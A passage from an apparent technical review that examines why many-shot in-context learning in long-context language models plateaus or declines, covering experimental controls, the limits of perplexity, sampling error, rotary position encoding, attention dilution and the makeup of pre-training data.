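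When a benchmark fills a long window with duplicated examples, even a perfect learner's curve should be flat once the new examples run out, so a chart should mark that point. In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and duplicated examples when a dataset had too few. Baek and colleagues did the same in the longest prompts of *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*. Synthetic examples avoid the repetition but may introduce errors.

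Shuffling the labels at random tests whether the model learns from the demonstrations at all. If accuracy stays the same, the model was relying on what it already knew, which is enough to explain a plateau.

Swapping two labels consistently is more informative. In the bank prompt, the experimenter could exchange "lost or stolen card" and "top up failed" throughout. Length and format stay almost the same and the demonstrations still determine the right answer, but the link between message and label becomes unfamiliar. If a model does well before the swap and badly after it, the cause is task shift or a failure to let the prompt override what the model learned in training.

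Reordering the demonstrations changes a prompt without changing its length, the number of demonstrations or their labels. When Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 Clinic-150 demonstrations by label, a Llama 2 model with a 32,000-token window was 25.7 points less accurate than with the same demonstrations in random order, so length alone can't explain the difference. Random reordering had a much smaller effect, and it changed less than half as many predictions with 1,000 demonstrations as with 10. A dataset stored in label order could therefore cause a steep drop in accuracy that looks like an effect of prompt length.

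The choice of demonstrations can lower accuracy as much, even in a short prompt. Ministral scored 68.1 per cent on competition mathematics when prompted with three randomly chosen worked solutions. It scored 26.5 per cent when Zhang and colleagues instead retrieved solutions by their similarity to the problem, from a pool that left out problems the model always solved. The number of demonstrations was the same, so their content must account for most of the gap.

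Another check is to include the test question and its answer among the demonstrations. Bertsch and colleagues did this with up to 250 demonstrations from Banking-77 and Clinic-150, and the two long-context versions of Llama 2 gave the right label about 98 per cent of the time. The models could therefore find a matching example at that length, so their errors on new questions must have some other cause. The test would be more useful at demonstration counts where accuracy declines.

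### Invalid answers

Constrained decoding forces a model to choose from a list of valid labels. Bertsch and colleagues did this by adding a large constant, at each step, to the score of every token that could continue a valid label. Without this constraint, the Llama 2 models were less accurate, especially on datasets with many labels, but their accuracy curves had the same general shape. On Banking-77, the curves levelled off slightly earlier.

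Token scores generally can't be changed directly in models reached through an API, but counting invalid answers gives a rough estimate of how much of a decline comes from format. Suppose accuracy falls from 80 to 70 per cent while invalid answers rise from 2 to 12 per cent. Accuracy among valid answers then falls only from 81.6 to 79.5 per cent, so nearly all of the decline comes from invalid answers. This estimate can mislead if the model tends to give invalid answers to the hardest questions, because the remaining questions are then easier.

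For tasks without a fixed list of answers, a second model can extract the final answer from the first model's output. Zhang and colleagues did this after testing several methods for automatically writing a model's instructions. Much of the apparent improvement from those methods disappeared, because they had mainly led the model to put its answer in the required format.

### Changing the model

A base model and its post-trained version have the same architecture and pre-training data. If the base model keeps improving as demonstrations are added and the post-trained version does not, the rarity of such long prompts in pre-training can't fully explain the post-trained model's failure. The two models' absolute performance is harder to compare than their rates of improvement, since post-training also changes how a model words its answers and how well it does with no demonstrations. Using constrained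 decoding on both models removes part of that difference.

Fine-tuning on the demonstrations tests whether they contain more to learn. If performance levels off at the same number of examples with fine-tuning as with prompting, the later examples are probably redundant or wrongly labelled, or the task is close to its ceiling. If performance continues to improve with fine-tuning, the examples held information that the model did not extract from the prompt. Either distribution shift or inefficient learning could be the cause, and fine-tuning cannot distinguish them because it never presents the model with a long prompt.

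Only a change in training can show whether the problem is the prompt's length or its form as a run of demonstrations. This requires four copies of the model instead of the two in the earlier experiment. One copy trains on ordinary text, another on long ordinary documents, a third on short runs of demonstrations and the last on long runs, with equal numbers of tokens and the tested task kept out of all four. The problem was length if training on long documents helps as much as training on long runs, and form if training on short runs helps the model with long prompts.

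Comparing existing models does not isolate the effect of distribution shift, because the models also differ in design. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data in the same order, then extended their context windows in the same way. The models differed in how they normalise internal values, whether parts of the attention mechanism share weights, whether some layers attend only to nearby text, and whether pre-training sequences held 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. Scores on a set of long-context tasks at 32,000 tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The shorter pre-training sequences lowered scores by only a point or two on average, while one change in normalisation made a difference of 6 points. A 10-point gap between two published models on a many-shot task may therefore have little to do with their training data.

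### Why low loss doesn't show that a prompt is familiar

It seems natural to measure familiarity directly, by asking how well the model predicts the prompt's own tokens. The usual measure is perplexity,

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

where n is the number of tokens and P is the probability that the model gave to each token after seeing the earlier ones. A model that gave every token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Lower values mean better predictions.

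Perplexity is good at detecting complete failure. *Giraffe* (2023) reports that perplexity rose sharply when the original LLaMA received more than about 2,000 tokens, the most it could handle. But within the range a model could handle, perplexity was much less sensitive to a decline in how well the model used the text.

Perplexity can hide a failure to use distant text, largely because it averages over all tokens and few of them depend on that text. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured this dependence in a set of government reports. They calculated each token's log-probability given all the preceding text, then subtracted its log-probability given only a short stretch just before it. The difference was greater than 2 for fewer than 10 per cent of tokens, meaning that the full text made those tokens more than seven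 times as probable. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) used a stricter test on similar documents, comparing the full text with the last 4,096 tokens, and only 1.42 per cent of tokens qualified. If a model lost all use of the more distant text, and the log-probability of those tokens fell by 2, the average log-probability would fall by 0.028 and perplexity would rise by less than 3 per cent.

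Fang and colleagues measured perplexity separately on the answer and on the surrounding words in a retrieval test, in which a model has to report a number from a given line of a long text. For two models, at lengths from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, perplexity on the answer tracked accuracy closely, while perplexity on the surrounding words was almost unrelated to it. They also devised a version of perplexity that counts only the tokens that depend on distant text. Across a range of models, this version had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on LongBench, a set of long-context tasks, while ordinary perplexity had almost none. Their results support using loss for many-shot prompts only when it is measured on the labels alone.

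The repeated format of a many-shot prompt also lowers a model's loss, whether or not training contained any such prompt. Government reports have this problem to a lesser degree. After a few demonstrations, the model can predict that "Intent:" follows each message and a blank line follows each label, so its loss on those tokens drops. Length alone can have a similar effect. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) gives the example of a short Chinese sentence with a perplexity of 17.21, which fell to 5.85 when a long string of nonsense words preceded it, even though the nonsense did not make the text more typical of training data.

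A model can also have low perplexity and still fail at the task. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) tested Llama 2 on arithmetic beyond its trained length of 4,096 tokens, using a method that compresses the positions in a long text into the range seen in training. With this method, perplexity at 8,192 tokens dropped from over 100 to 4.39, but this did not mean the model could do the arithmetic at that length. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, the loss at the end of long-context extension explained only 6 per cent of the variation in later long-context scores.

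Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that if a transformer with the usual kinds of position signal can copy some indefinitely long string of zeros and ones with complete certainty, there are other long strings that it copies wrongly, although its average loss on them approaches zero. For example, given a long row of zeros ending in a single one, the model outputs all zeros, and the loss from that one mistake is negligible when averaged over the whole string. They also cite earlier work in which image models gave higher likelihoods to images from outside their training distribution than to images from inside it, so even a correctly measured likelihood isn't a reliable test of what training contained. When the training data are public, searching them gives a direct answer.

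### Sampling error

All of these comparisons depend on differences that may be smaller than the noise. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n independent questions, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

Bertsch and colleagues used 250 test questions per dataset. Their 80,000-token Llama 2 reached 88 per cent accuracy on Banking-77 with random demonstrations, for which the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 250), or about 2.1 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 4 points either way. If two accuracies on a curve were measured on separate sets of 250 questions, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.9 points, so a 3-point dip could easily occur by chance. Zou and colleagues used at most 200 questions per task, so at 50 per cent accuracy the standard error is at least 3.5 points.

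The calculation is too pessimistic when researchers test every prompt on the same questions, as they usually do, because a hard question is hard at every length. The standard error then depends on how many answers change. Suppose that the number of correct answers falls from 220 to 213 out of 250, a dip of 2.8 points. If b answers went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. With 10 answers lost and 3 gained, the standard error is 1.4 points and the dip is close to significant. With 30 lost and 23 gained, it is 2.9 points and the dip could easily be chance. Readers can't distinguish the two cases from published accuracies alone, but Bertsch and colleagues released their models' individual predictions, which makes the check possible.

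Averaging over ten random selections of demonstrations, as they did, reduces the noise from the choice of examples and shows how much the results depend on that choice. It doesn't make the 250 questions more representative of the task.

Measuring a dip from the highest point on the curve exaggerates it, because the highest of several noisy scores was probably raised by chance. If a curve were flat and had eight points, each with an independent error of 2.1 points, its highest point would exceed its last by 2.9 points on average. The real bias is smaller, because errors on shared questions are correlated. It is safer to choose the peak on one set of questions and measure the dip on another.

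Designs that separate causes need even larger tests. In the first invented table, length lowered accuracy by 7 points more with 300 demonstrations than with 30. That difference combines the errors of four accuracies, and with 250 separate questions in each cell its standard error is 5.5 points. Reducing the standard error to 3.5 points, half the effect, would take about 620 questions per cell.

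## Positions and attention in prompts longer than the training data

A longer prompt puts some tokens further apart than was usual in training, and it makes every token compete with more others for the model's attention. Training the model on more long text can get it used to large distances, but may do less about the competition, which comes from how a transformer computes attention.

### How a transformer represents distance

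Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. A head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of them a list of d numbers. To update the token at position m, it compares that token's query q with the key kₙ of every token n up to and including m:

sₙ = q · kₙ / √d,  aₙ = exp(sₙ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

The score sₙ is high when the query and the key point in similar directions. The softmax formula for aₙ turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. When a model is about to label the bank message about a stolen wallet, a head that looks up similar examples would give most of its weight to demonstrations about lost cards.

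Attention also needs a signal for the order of the tokens. According to An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, mainstream models such as Llama and Qwen use rotary position encoding. This method splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a plane, and rotates arrow r of the token at position m by the angle mθᵣ. The rotation adds (m − n)θᵣ to the angle between two arrows at positions m and n, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are and not on where in the text they stand:

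s(m, n) = (1/√d) Σᵣ |qᵣ| |kᵣ| cos((m − n)θᵣ + φᵣ),  θᵣ = b^(−2r/d).

Here |qᵣ| and |kᵣ| are the lengths of the arrows, φᵣ is the angle between them before rotation, and r runs from 0 to d/2 − 1. The base b was 10,000 in the original design.

With d = 128, the fastest of the 64 arrows turns by 57 degrees per token and the slowest by 0.0066 degrees. Over a training sequence of 4,096 tokens, the fastest goes round hundreds of times, but the slowest turns only 27 degrees, and 18 of the 64 never complete a circle. In a much longer prompt, at a distance of about 27,000 tokens, the slowest arrow has turned 180 degrees, so its contribution to the score has the opposite sign from the one at distance zero. Such a combination of angles never occurred in training, so a relevant token may get a low score and an irrelevant one a high score. This fits the sharp rise in perplexity when the original LLaMA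 received more than about 2,000 tokens.

### Stretching the window

Position interpolation avoids unseen angles by dividing every position by a constant. Extending a window from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens requires a constant of eight, so the model rotates tokens 32,000 apart as though they were 4,000 apart. But neighbouring tokens are then an eighth of a position apart, a spacing that is also absent from the original training and makes word order harder to distinguish. Developers therefore continue training for a while at the new length.

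Another method raises the base b, which greatly slows the slow arrows but barely affects the fast ones. With a base of 500,000 in the example above, all 18 slow arrows stay within the angles they covered in training up to a distance of about 68,000 tokens, while the fastest arrow turns exactly as before. *Learning how to Forget* (Seeger, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes LongRoPE as a method that searches for a non-uniform change to the rotation and extends the window in several stages.

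A model may fail to use distant text even when its position angles are within the range seen in training. When Llama 2 ran with compressed positions at 8,192 tokens, its perplexity recovered but its arithmetic performance did not. Long-context extension trains a model on some long text, but how much training it gets at each distance depends on the training sequences.

### Rare distances inside the advertised window

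A sequence of L tokens contains L − i pairs of tokens at distance i, so the number of pairs falls from L − 1 for neighbouring tokens to one at distance L − 1. The share of pairs further apart than a fraction x of the sequence is about (1 − x)², so about a quarter are more than L/2 apart and about a sixteenth are more than 3L/4 apart. In a sequence that fills Olmo 3's extended window of about 65,000 tokens, about 11 per cent of pairs are more than 44,000 tokens apart, and the share is smaller in shorter sequences.

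Shorter documents lower these shares, since a document of 1,000 tokens has no two tokens 1,000 apart. Developers can pack several documents into one sequence, but then the tokens in distant pairs mostly come from unrelated texts, and the model learns little from them about using distant information. An and colleagues measured the shares in SlimPajama, a public training corpus of 627 billion tokens, cut into sequences of at most 2,048 tokens. Fewer than 20 per cent of pairs were 1,024 or more tokens apart, and fewer than 5 per cent were 1,536 or more apart.

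To see whether this rarity matters, An and colleagues pre-trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters on SlimPajama, one with sequences of 2,048 tokens and one with 4,096. They hid four six-digit numbers in a text and recorded the longest text in which each model could find at least two. The model trained on longer sequences reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. However, both reached 1,280 tokens once training had included about 100 billion pairs at that distance. This result alone doesn't prove that the pairs made the difference, because it comes from only two models and the number of distant pairs rises with total training.

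An and colleagues' remedy, STRING, provides better evidence because it changes neither the weights nor the prompt. It subtracts about a third of the window's length from every distance larger than that. In a window of 128,000 tokens, the model then treats tokens 120,000 apart as if they were about 77,000 apart, a distance far more common in its training. Across seven models, the average score on the four-number test rose from 67.8 to 85.7 per cent. On RULER, a wider set of long-context tasks, STRING raised the score of Llama 3.1 70B at 128,000 tokens from 66.6 to 81.7. The 8-billion-parameter version gained only 3 points overall, and 1.4 on the tasks that aggregate information from the whole text.

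Rare distances therefore caused a good part of these retrieval failures, which occurred well within the context windows that the developers advertised. An and colleagues did not try STRING on many-shot prompts, though the experiment would be easy to run. If STRING raised accuracy at high shot counts, rare distances would partly explain the errors there too.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a theoretical version of the argument by deriving a limit on how much training can change the attention between two positions. The limit is proportional to how often that pair contributes to the training signal, so attention across very rare distances would stay nearly as it was before training. This is probably too pessimistic for rotary encoding, where the same weights produce the attention scores at every distance, so training at short distances also changes the scores at long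 ones.

Token distances that were rare in training are more likely to make accuracy on many-shot prompts level off than fall as demonstrations are added. If a model uses only the nearest 30,000 tokens well, demonstrations further back add little, but the nearer ones are as useful as before. Accuracy would fall only if the distant demonstrations also drew attention away from the near ones.

### Attention spread over more tokens

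Suppose that one relevant token scores 8 higher than all the others, which have equal scores. Its weight among n tokens is

a = e⁸ / (e⁸ + n − 1).

If the relevant token's attention score is 8 higher than that of every other token, it receives 75 per cent of the attention in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 3 per cent in a prompt of 100,000. The token is as good a match as before, but the small weights of the other tokens add up to nearly all of the attention. To keep 75 per cent among 100,000 tokens, the gap in scores would have to grow from 8 to about 12.6.

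*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that such dilution eventually affects every transformer that has a finite vocabulary and applies softmax to the whole text. Once the model's parameters are fixed, a head's scores stay within fixed bounds, however long the text is. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by δ, no token in a text of n tokens can have an attention weight above e^δ / n, which approaches zero as n grows. Training on long text can widen the range of scores and so postpone dilution to greater lengths, but it cannot remove the limit. A wider range also requires larger parameters, which Veličković and colleagues argue encourage overfitting. Dilution could therefore lower accuracy on a long prompt even if prompts of that length were common in training.

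The proof doesn't establish at what length this becomes serious. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread of scores in Gemma 2B, a small open model, on about 4,000 tokens of code. The spread averaged 5.7 per head, and the largest was 14.8. With a spread of 5.7, a single token could get at most 23 per cent of the weight among 1,000 tokens and 0.3 per cent among 100,000. With a spread of 14.8, it could still get 96 per cent among 100,000. Most heads would therefore be unable to pick out one token in a long many-shot prompt, but a few might have enough range.

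Veličković and colleagues trained a model with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6 per cent with 16 items, 53.8 per cent with 1,024 and 12.4 per cent with 16,384. The training data contained no sets larger than 16, so this decline doesn't measure only the effect of spreading attention over more items. When they sharpened the head's attention without retraining, accuracy at 1,024 items rose only to 57.7 per cent.

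Many-shot prompts are partly protected against dilution because relevant demonstrations increase along with irrelevant ones. If one token in every 1,000 is relevant and has an attention score 8 higher than the rest, a prompt of 100,000 tokens contains 100 relevant tokens, which together receive 75 per cent of the weight. Random demonstrations from Banking-77 roughly fit this pattern, since each label recurs at a steady rate. Dilution is a greater threat when the model depends on a single demonstration, or on an instruction that appears only once at the top.

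Measurements in real models suggest that the content of the other tokens matters much more than their number. In the experiments on finding a four-digit code, Liu measured how much attention the relevant statement received from the eight heads that attended to it most in a short text. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, this attention explained 35 to 58 per cent of the variation in how much probability the correct code lost, depending on the model, while text length explained 2 to 8 per cent. For one Qwen model, the loss stayed near zero until attention on the statement had dropped to about 0.35, and then rose steeply. These are correlations, because Liu did not alter the attention directly. In texts without a contradictory statement, attention explained at most 10 per cent of the variation.

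### Experiments that add only length

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* reports the most direct test of length. The researchers split each problem into the information needed to solve it and the question, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the two. Llama 3.1 8B could still recite both parts word for word for 97 per cent of MMLU exam problems, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24 points. In another condition, they put whitespace before the whole problem, so the information stayed next to the question. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler.

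| Task | Llama, essays between | Llama, whitespace before | Mistral, essays between | Mistral, whitespace before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | −85.0 | −20.0 | −66.0 | −17.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −12.3 | −7.1 | −34.2 | −7.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | −47.6 | −18.3 | −34.8 | −9.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | −24.2 | −19.4 | −20.3 | −10.1 |

All these prompts fit within the models' advertised windows. Adding whitespace in front did not change the distance between the information and the question, so greater distance cannot explain the losses. But these losses probably overstate the harm from length, since whitespace did far more harm than neutral text in Liu's comparison.

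The researchers also had Mistral copy the relevant information from the long prompt and then solve the problem in a new, short one. When the long prompt contained about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. The long prompt had evidently interfered more with solving the problem than with finding the information. Larger models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace between the information and the question, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and 1 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on GSM8K and lost 4 on MMLU.

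Recent reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, also lose accuracy when unrelated text precedes a problem. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put text from Shakespeare's plays before 400 olympiad mathematics problems. Accuracy fell in all five models they tested. It fell from 73.8 to 64.0 per cent for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 82.8 to 80.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. The models also wrote fewer reasoning tokens, about half as many in the case of gpt-oss-120b. Most of the reduction came after the model had found its first candidate answer, so it was checking its work less.

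Length was only part of the reason. Rodionov and colleagues found that a few hundred extra tokens could shorten the reasoning of one Qwen model by 18 per cent. Giving Gemini two problems in one message added much less text than the Shakespeare did, but still lowered its accuracy to 67.0 per cent. A many-shot prompt also surrounds the question with other problems, so it might shorten reasoning similarly, whatever its length.

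Other experiments suggest that the content of the filler or the difficulty of the task affects performance on long prompts. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) padded questions about Korean spelling with Korean prose, English text, symbols or lists. Some models' results varied with the type of padding and were especially poor with English, so the paper concluded that length was not a universal bottleneck. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested tasks of 2 to 32 dependent steps. Padding lowered success overall but barely changed the rate at which success declined with each doubling of the number of steps. Compressing the context made the decline steeper.

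### How much of a many-shot decline length could explain

Length is a poor explanation for declines that begin well within the trained range. The smaller EvaLM's decline, for example, began at about 2,000 tokens. In a full training sequence of 8,192 tokens, 57 per cent of token pairs are more than 2,000 tokens apart, so such distances were common in training.

Length alone also does not easily explain why the same model gets worse at one task and better at another. When the number of demonstrations rose from 256 to 512, Qwen 2.5 lost 25 points on MathQA and gained 13 on GSM8K. Length could explain this only if the MathQA prompts were much longer than the GSM8K prompts, or if MathQA were far more sensitive to length.

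The best candidates for an effect of length are the performance declines in prompts of several hundred thousand tokens, such as those in news summarisation with Gemini 1.5 and in mathematics with the million-token Qwen models. Tokens that far apart are probably rare in training even when the context window allows them. But those experiments increased the number of demonstrations and the number of tokens together, so we don't know how much of the decline came from length.

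Even a small loss from prompt length could contribute to a plateau. On the eight tasks where GPT-4.1 benefited from a many-shot prompt, about 40,000 extra tokens raised scores by only 3.9 points. If that much extra length lowered scores by 2 or 3 points, as it might on reasoning tasks, it would have offset around 40 per cent of the gain from the demonstrations.

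## How often pre-training data contain many-example documents

Any long text, even a novel, trains a model on large distances between tokens, but training it on the form of a many-shot prompt requires documents that repeat one pattern of input and output hundreds of times. Such documents exist, though no one seems to have published a count of them for any large corpus. The available evidence is indirect and comes mainly from document lengths and the rules developers use to select text.

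### Texts that resemble a many-shot prompt

Several ordinary kinds of document are laid out like many-shot prompts. A bilingual word list pairs a word with its translation on every line, a table repeats the same columns, and an exercise book sets twenty sums of one type. But a many-shot prompt is useful because earlier pairs help to predict later outputs, and many of these documents lack that property. Knowing that *Hund* means dog does not help to translate *Katze*. Exercise books often print the answers at the back, far from the questions. In tables and server logs, earlier rows help to predict later ones only where one column depends on the others, as when the tax is always a fifth of the price.

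Software tests come closest. These lines check a function that forms English plurals:

```
assert plural("box") == "boxes"
assert plural("city") == "cities"
assert plural("day") == "days"
```

In some test files, each line gives an input and its correct output, and all the lines follow one set of rules that a reader could work out from enough of them. A test file with several hundred such lines would have the form of a many-shot prompt.

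The figures for Olmo 3 do not show how common any of these documents are, because Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages into 24 topics rather than by format. They did deliberately add question-and-answer material, including 101 million synthetic flashcards made from Reddit posts, which averaged 58 tokens each and supplied 5.9 per cent of the midtraining tokens. At that share, a sequence of 8,192 tokens would contain about eight flashcards on average, scattered among other documents, which is closer to a few-shot prompt than to a many-shot one. When flashcards cover unrelated subjects, seeing one helps a model predict the answer to another no more than seeing one entry in a word list helps it predict the next.

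For the extension stage, Ettinger and colleagues inserted synthetic tasks into academic documents of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. They divided each document into two to eight parts and had an earlier Olmo model write tasks about each part. Some tasks ask how often each of five common words occurs in the part, so a document could contain 10 to 40 such questions. Others present a phrase from the text in one of 12 styles, including a set of flashcards, a school quiz and a list of true or false claims. The answers depend on the surrounding text, so earlier questions and answers help little with later ones.

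### How long the documents are

Most web pages are short. *Dolma 3*, an unofficial online summary of Olmo 3's pre-training data, lists 3.15 billion web pages with 4.51 trillion tokens, or about 1,400 tokens per page. The 83.8 million academic documents average about 9,600 tokens. The 2,000-demonstration intent prompt has 44,000 tokens, about 30 times as many as the average web page.

Long documents are still plentiful in absolute terms. The table covers the academic PDFs that Ettinger and colleagues collected for long-context extension, and how much of their text went into the smaller model's 50-billion-token mixture.

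| Length (tokens) | Documents collected | Tokens collected (billions) | Tokens used (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000–16,000 | 12.7 million | 144 | 2.3 |
| 16,000–32,000 | 5.1 million | 115 | 1.9 |
| 32,000–64,000 | 2.3 million | 106 | 12.8, of which 8.0 with inserted tasks |
| 64,000–128,000 | 1.05 million | 96 | 0 |
| 128,000–256,000 | 342,000 | 61 | 0 |
| Over 256,000 | 140,000 | 84 | 0 |

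About 40 per cent of the text collected for Olmo 3 was in documents of more than 64,000 tokens. The training mixture included none of these documents, presumably because they would not fit in the extended context window. So Olmo 3 was not limited by the supply of long text.

Long documents can make a model worse at short tasks, which is one reason to limit their share of the training data. In an early test with 10 billion training tokens, a mixture with 66 per cent long documents lowered scores on ordinary benchmarks by 2.5 points, compared with 0.8 points for a mixture with 34 per cent. Ettinger and colleagues chose the smaller share and filled the rest with midtraining data, in which documents average about 420 tokens. They packed many of these short documents into each long sequence but blocked attention between them, so the model could not treat adjacent flashcards as a single run of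 examples.

*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that developers have converged on 25 to 30 per cent long text, but this probably overstates their agreement. ProLong, a recipe by Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024), uses about 60 per cent, mostly books and code repositories. The amount of extension training varies even more. Ettinger and colleagues report a range from under 20 billion tokens for Nemotron Nano 2 to 840 billion for DeepSeek V3.1.

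Long documents also differ in content. Some of the long-context training for Mellum2, a coding model from JetBrains, used records of software agents at work. These records alternate between commands and results, so they resemble a series of demonstrations more closely than a novel does, although the commands keep changing. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes cutting back long reasoning traces, which had dominated the longest documents and pushed the model towards reasoning-style output.

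The two teams disagree about what works in long-context training. When the Mellum2 developers added Olmo 3's long-context mixture to their own, scores on RULER fell by 2 to 3 points at every length. They also saw almost no improvement after about 30 billion tokens of long-context training, while Ettinger and colleagues found that longer training helped. Both teams relied on RULER, which mainly tests retrieval and counting, so their results don't show which mixture would be better for many-shot prompts.

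### What repetition filters remove

Developers of web corpora discard highly repetitive pages because much repeated text is menus, spam and boilerplate. Many still use limits from *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher model. Rae and colleagues removed a page if more than 30 per cent of its lines duplicated other lines on the page, or if the duplicate lines contained more than 20 per cent of its characters. They also set limits on repeated phrases.

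A long classification prompt would fail these tests, as a calculation for an invented web page shows. Suppose that the page has 1,000 demonstrations of two lines each, with a message on one line and one of 50 labels on the next. If all the messages differ and every label occurs, 50 of the label lines are new and 950 repeat an earlier line. The duplicates are 950 of 2,000 lines, or 47.5 per cent. With n demonstrations and k labels, the share is

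(n − k) / 2n,

which exceeds 30 per cent as soon as n is greater than 2.5k. Six demonstrations are enough with two labels, and 193 with the 77 labels of Banking-77. The invented page also has too many duplicate characters. If its lines were as long as those in the first bank demonstration, 62 characters for the message and 27 for the label, repeated labels would make up 29 per cent of the text.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues adopted the Gopher rules for the corpora in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) and lowered the limit on the share of characters in duplicate lines to 10 per cent. They also dropped pages on which at least 67 per cent of the lines have fewer than 30 characters, which would remove most word lists.

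For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed web pages with a lot of internal repetition and PDFs that were more than 30 per cent tables or more than 20 per cent numbers. Before long-context extension, they measured how much each PDF shrank under gzip, a standard compression program, and discarded the fifth that shrank most and the fifth that shrank least. Repeated labels and field names compress very well, so a PDF of labelled demonstrations would probably have been discarded.

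Repetition filters let through many-example documents in which all the outputs differ. Neither a list of 1,000 sentences with their translations nor a book of worked problems contains duplicate lines. A page of classification examples with each message and its label on one line would also pass the duplicate-line test, though it might fail the limits on repeated phrases. The calculation does not apply to code or synthetic data, which developers usually select by other rules, or to tables, whose rows need not repeat.

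The filters should therefore make long runs of labelled examples rarer in training than long runs of translations or solutions. Yet accuracy improves most reliably in classification, while several of the clearest declines involve worked mathematics. If the rarity of the form were the main limit on many-shot prompts, classification should suffer most, so repetition filters are unlikely to be a major cause of the declines. This comparison does not rule out an effect of form, because labelled messages are also much shorter than mathematical solutions.

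### Which properties of text produce in-context learning

Models can acquire in-context learning without training on long lists of demonstrations. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on sequences of handwritten characters and their labels. The transformers learned to use the examples in a sequence when the data were bursty, meaning that a character that appeared once in a sequence was likely to appear there again. Having many rare characters also helped. Ordinary prose is also bursty. For example, a rare surname may occur fifty times in one article.

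In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024), Yanda Chen and colleagues looked for the source of in-context learning in pre-training text. A parallel structure is a pair of phrases in the same context window that follow a similar template, such as "the train to Leeds was late" and, a page later, "the bus to York was full". They identified such pairs by testing whether training a model on one phrase improved its prediction of the other. Removing parallel structures from the training data lowered in-context learning accuracy by 51 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for removing random text.

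This is good evidence that models can learn in-context learning from ordinary text, so a shortage of many-example documents need not prevent it. It is less clear how far the ability extends. A single pair of phrases trains a model to use one earlier example. That may be nearly enough for intent classification, where the model mostly looks up similar messages, but it gives little practice in combining hundreds of examples to infer a rule.

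The order of documents matters too. Developers usually put unrelated documents next to each other in a training sequence. For *In-Context Pretraining* (2023), Shi, Min and colleagues instead placed related documents together, so that earlier ones could help predict later ones. In-context learning scores improved by 8 per cent on average and reading comprehension by 15 per cent, although the documents were the same. Blocking attention between documents would remove this benefit. Ettinger and colleagues did so in Olmo 3's extension stage because they packed documents without regard to subject and wanted to keep unrelated text from distracting the model.

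Chiang and Yogatama (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning with a Pelican Soup Framework*, name three differences between demonstration prompts and ordinary text. The layout is rare, the label words occur far more often than usual, and a label may have a meaning that it never had in training. They then derive a limit on how much these differences can cost. If the model may output only valid labels, and the prompt's inputs resemble those of some kind of document in the training distribution, the expected average loss on the labels satisfies

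average loss ≤ (1/T) · log( 1 / P(z, g) ),

where T is the number of demonstrations, z is the link between the labels and their meanings, g is the kind of document the prompt resembles, and P is the probability of that combination in the training distribution.

A rare format thus adds a fixed penalty to the total loss, and the penalty per demonstration shrinks as demonstrations are added. If P is one in a billion, the logarithm is about 20.7. With 10 demonstrations, the average loss is at most 2.07, which guarantees the right labels a typical probability of only 13 per cent. With 1,000 demonstrations, the average loss is at most 0.021, and the guaranteed probability is 98 per cent. An unfamiliar format should therefore do the most harm in short prompts and very little in many-shot ones. But the result applies to an ideal model that has learned the training distribution perfectly. Chiang and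 Yogatama acknowledge that a real model must still generalise to prompts that had a low probability in training.

Chiang and Yogatama tested this generalisation with a six-layer transformer trained on an artificial language of logical proofs. The prompts gave only the premises and a label, without the intermediate steps included in the training documents. They conclude that the model generalised well, but the scores with four demonstrations are weak evidence for this. On the simplest tasks, which had two possible labels, accuracy was 57.1 per cent, not far above guessing. It rose to 91.7 per cent when the demonstrations included the steps. Some of this gain probably comes from a more familiar format, but writing out the steps also makes the problem easier. Using rare symbols as labels made little difference, with accuracy at 55.6 per cent compared with the original 57.1 per cent.

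### What longer training sequences cost

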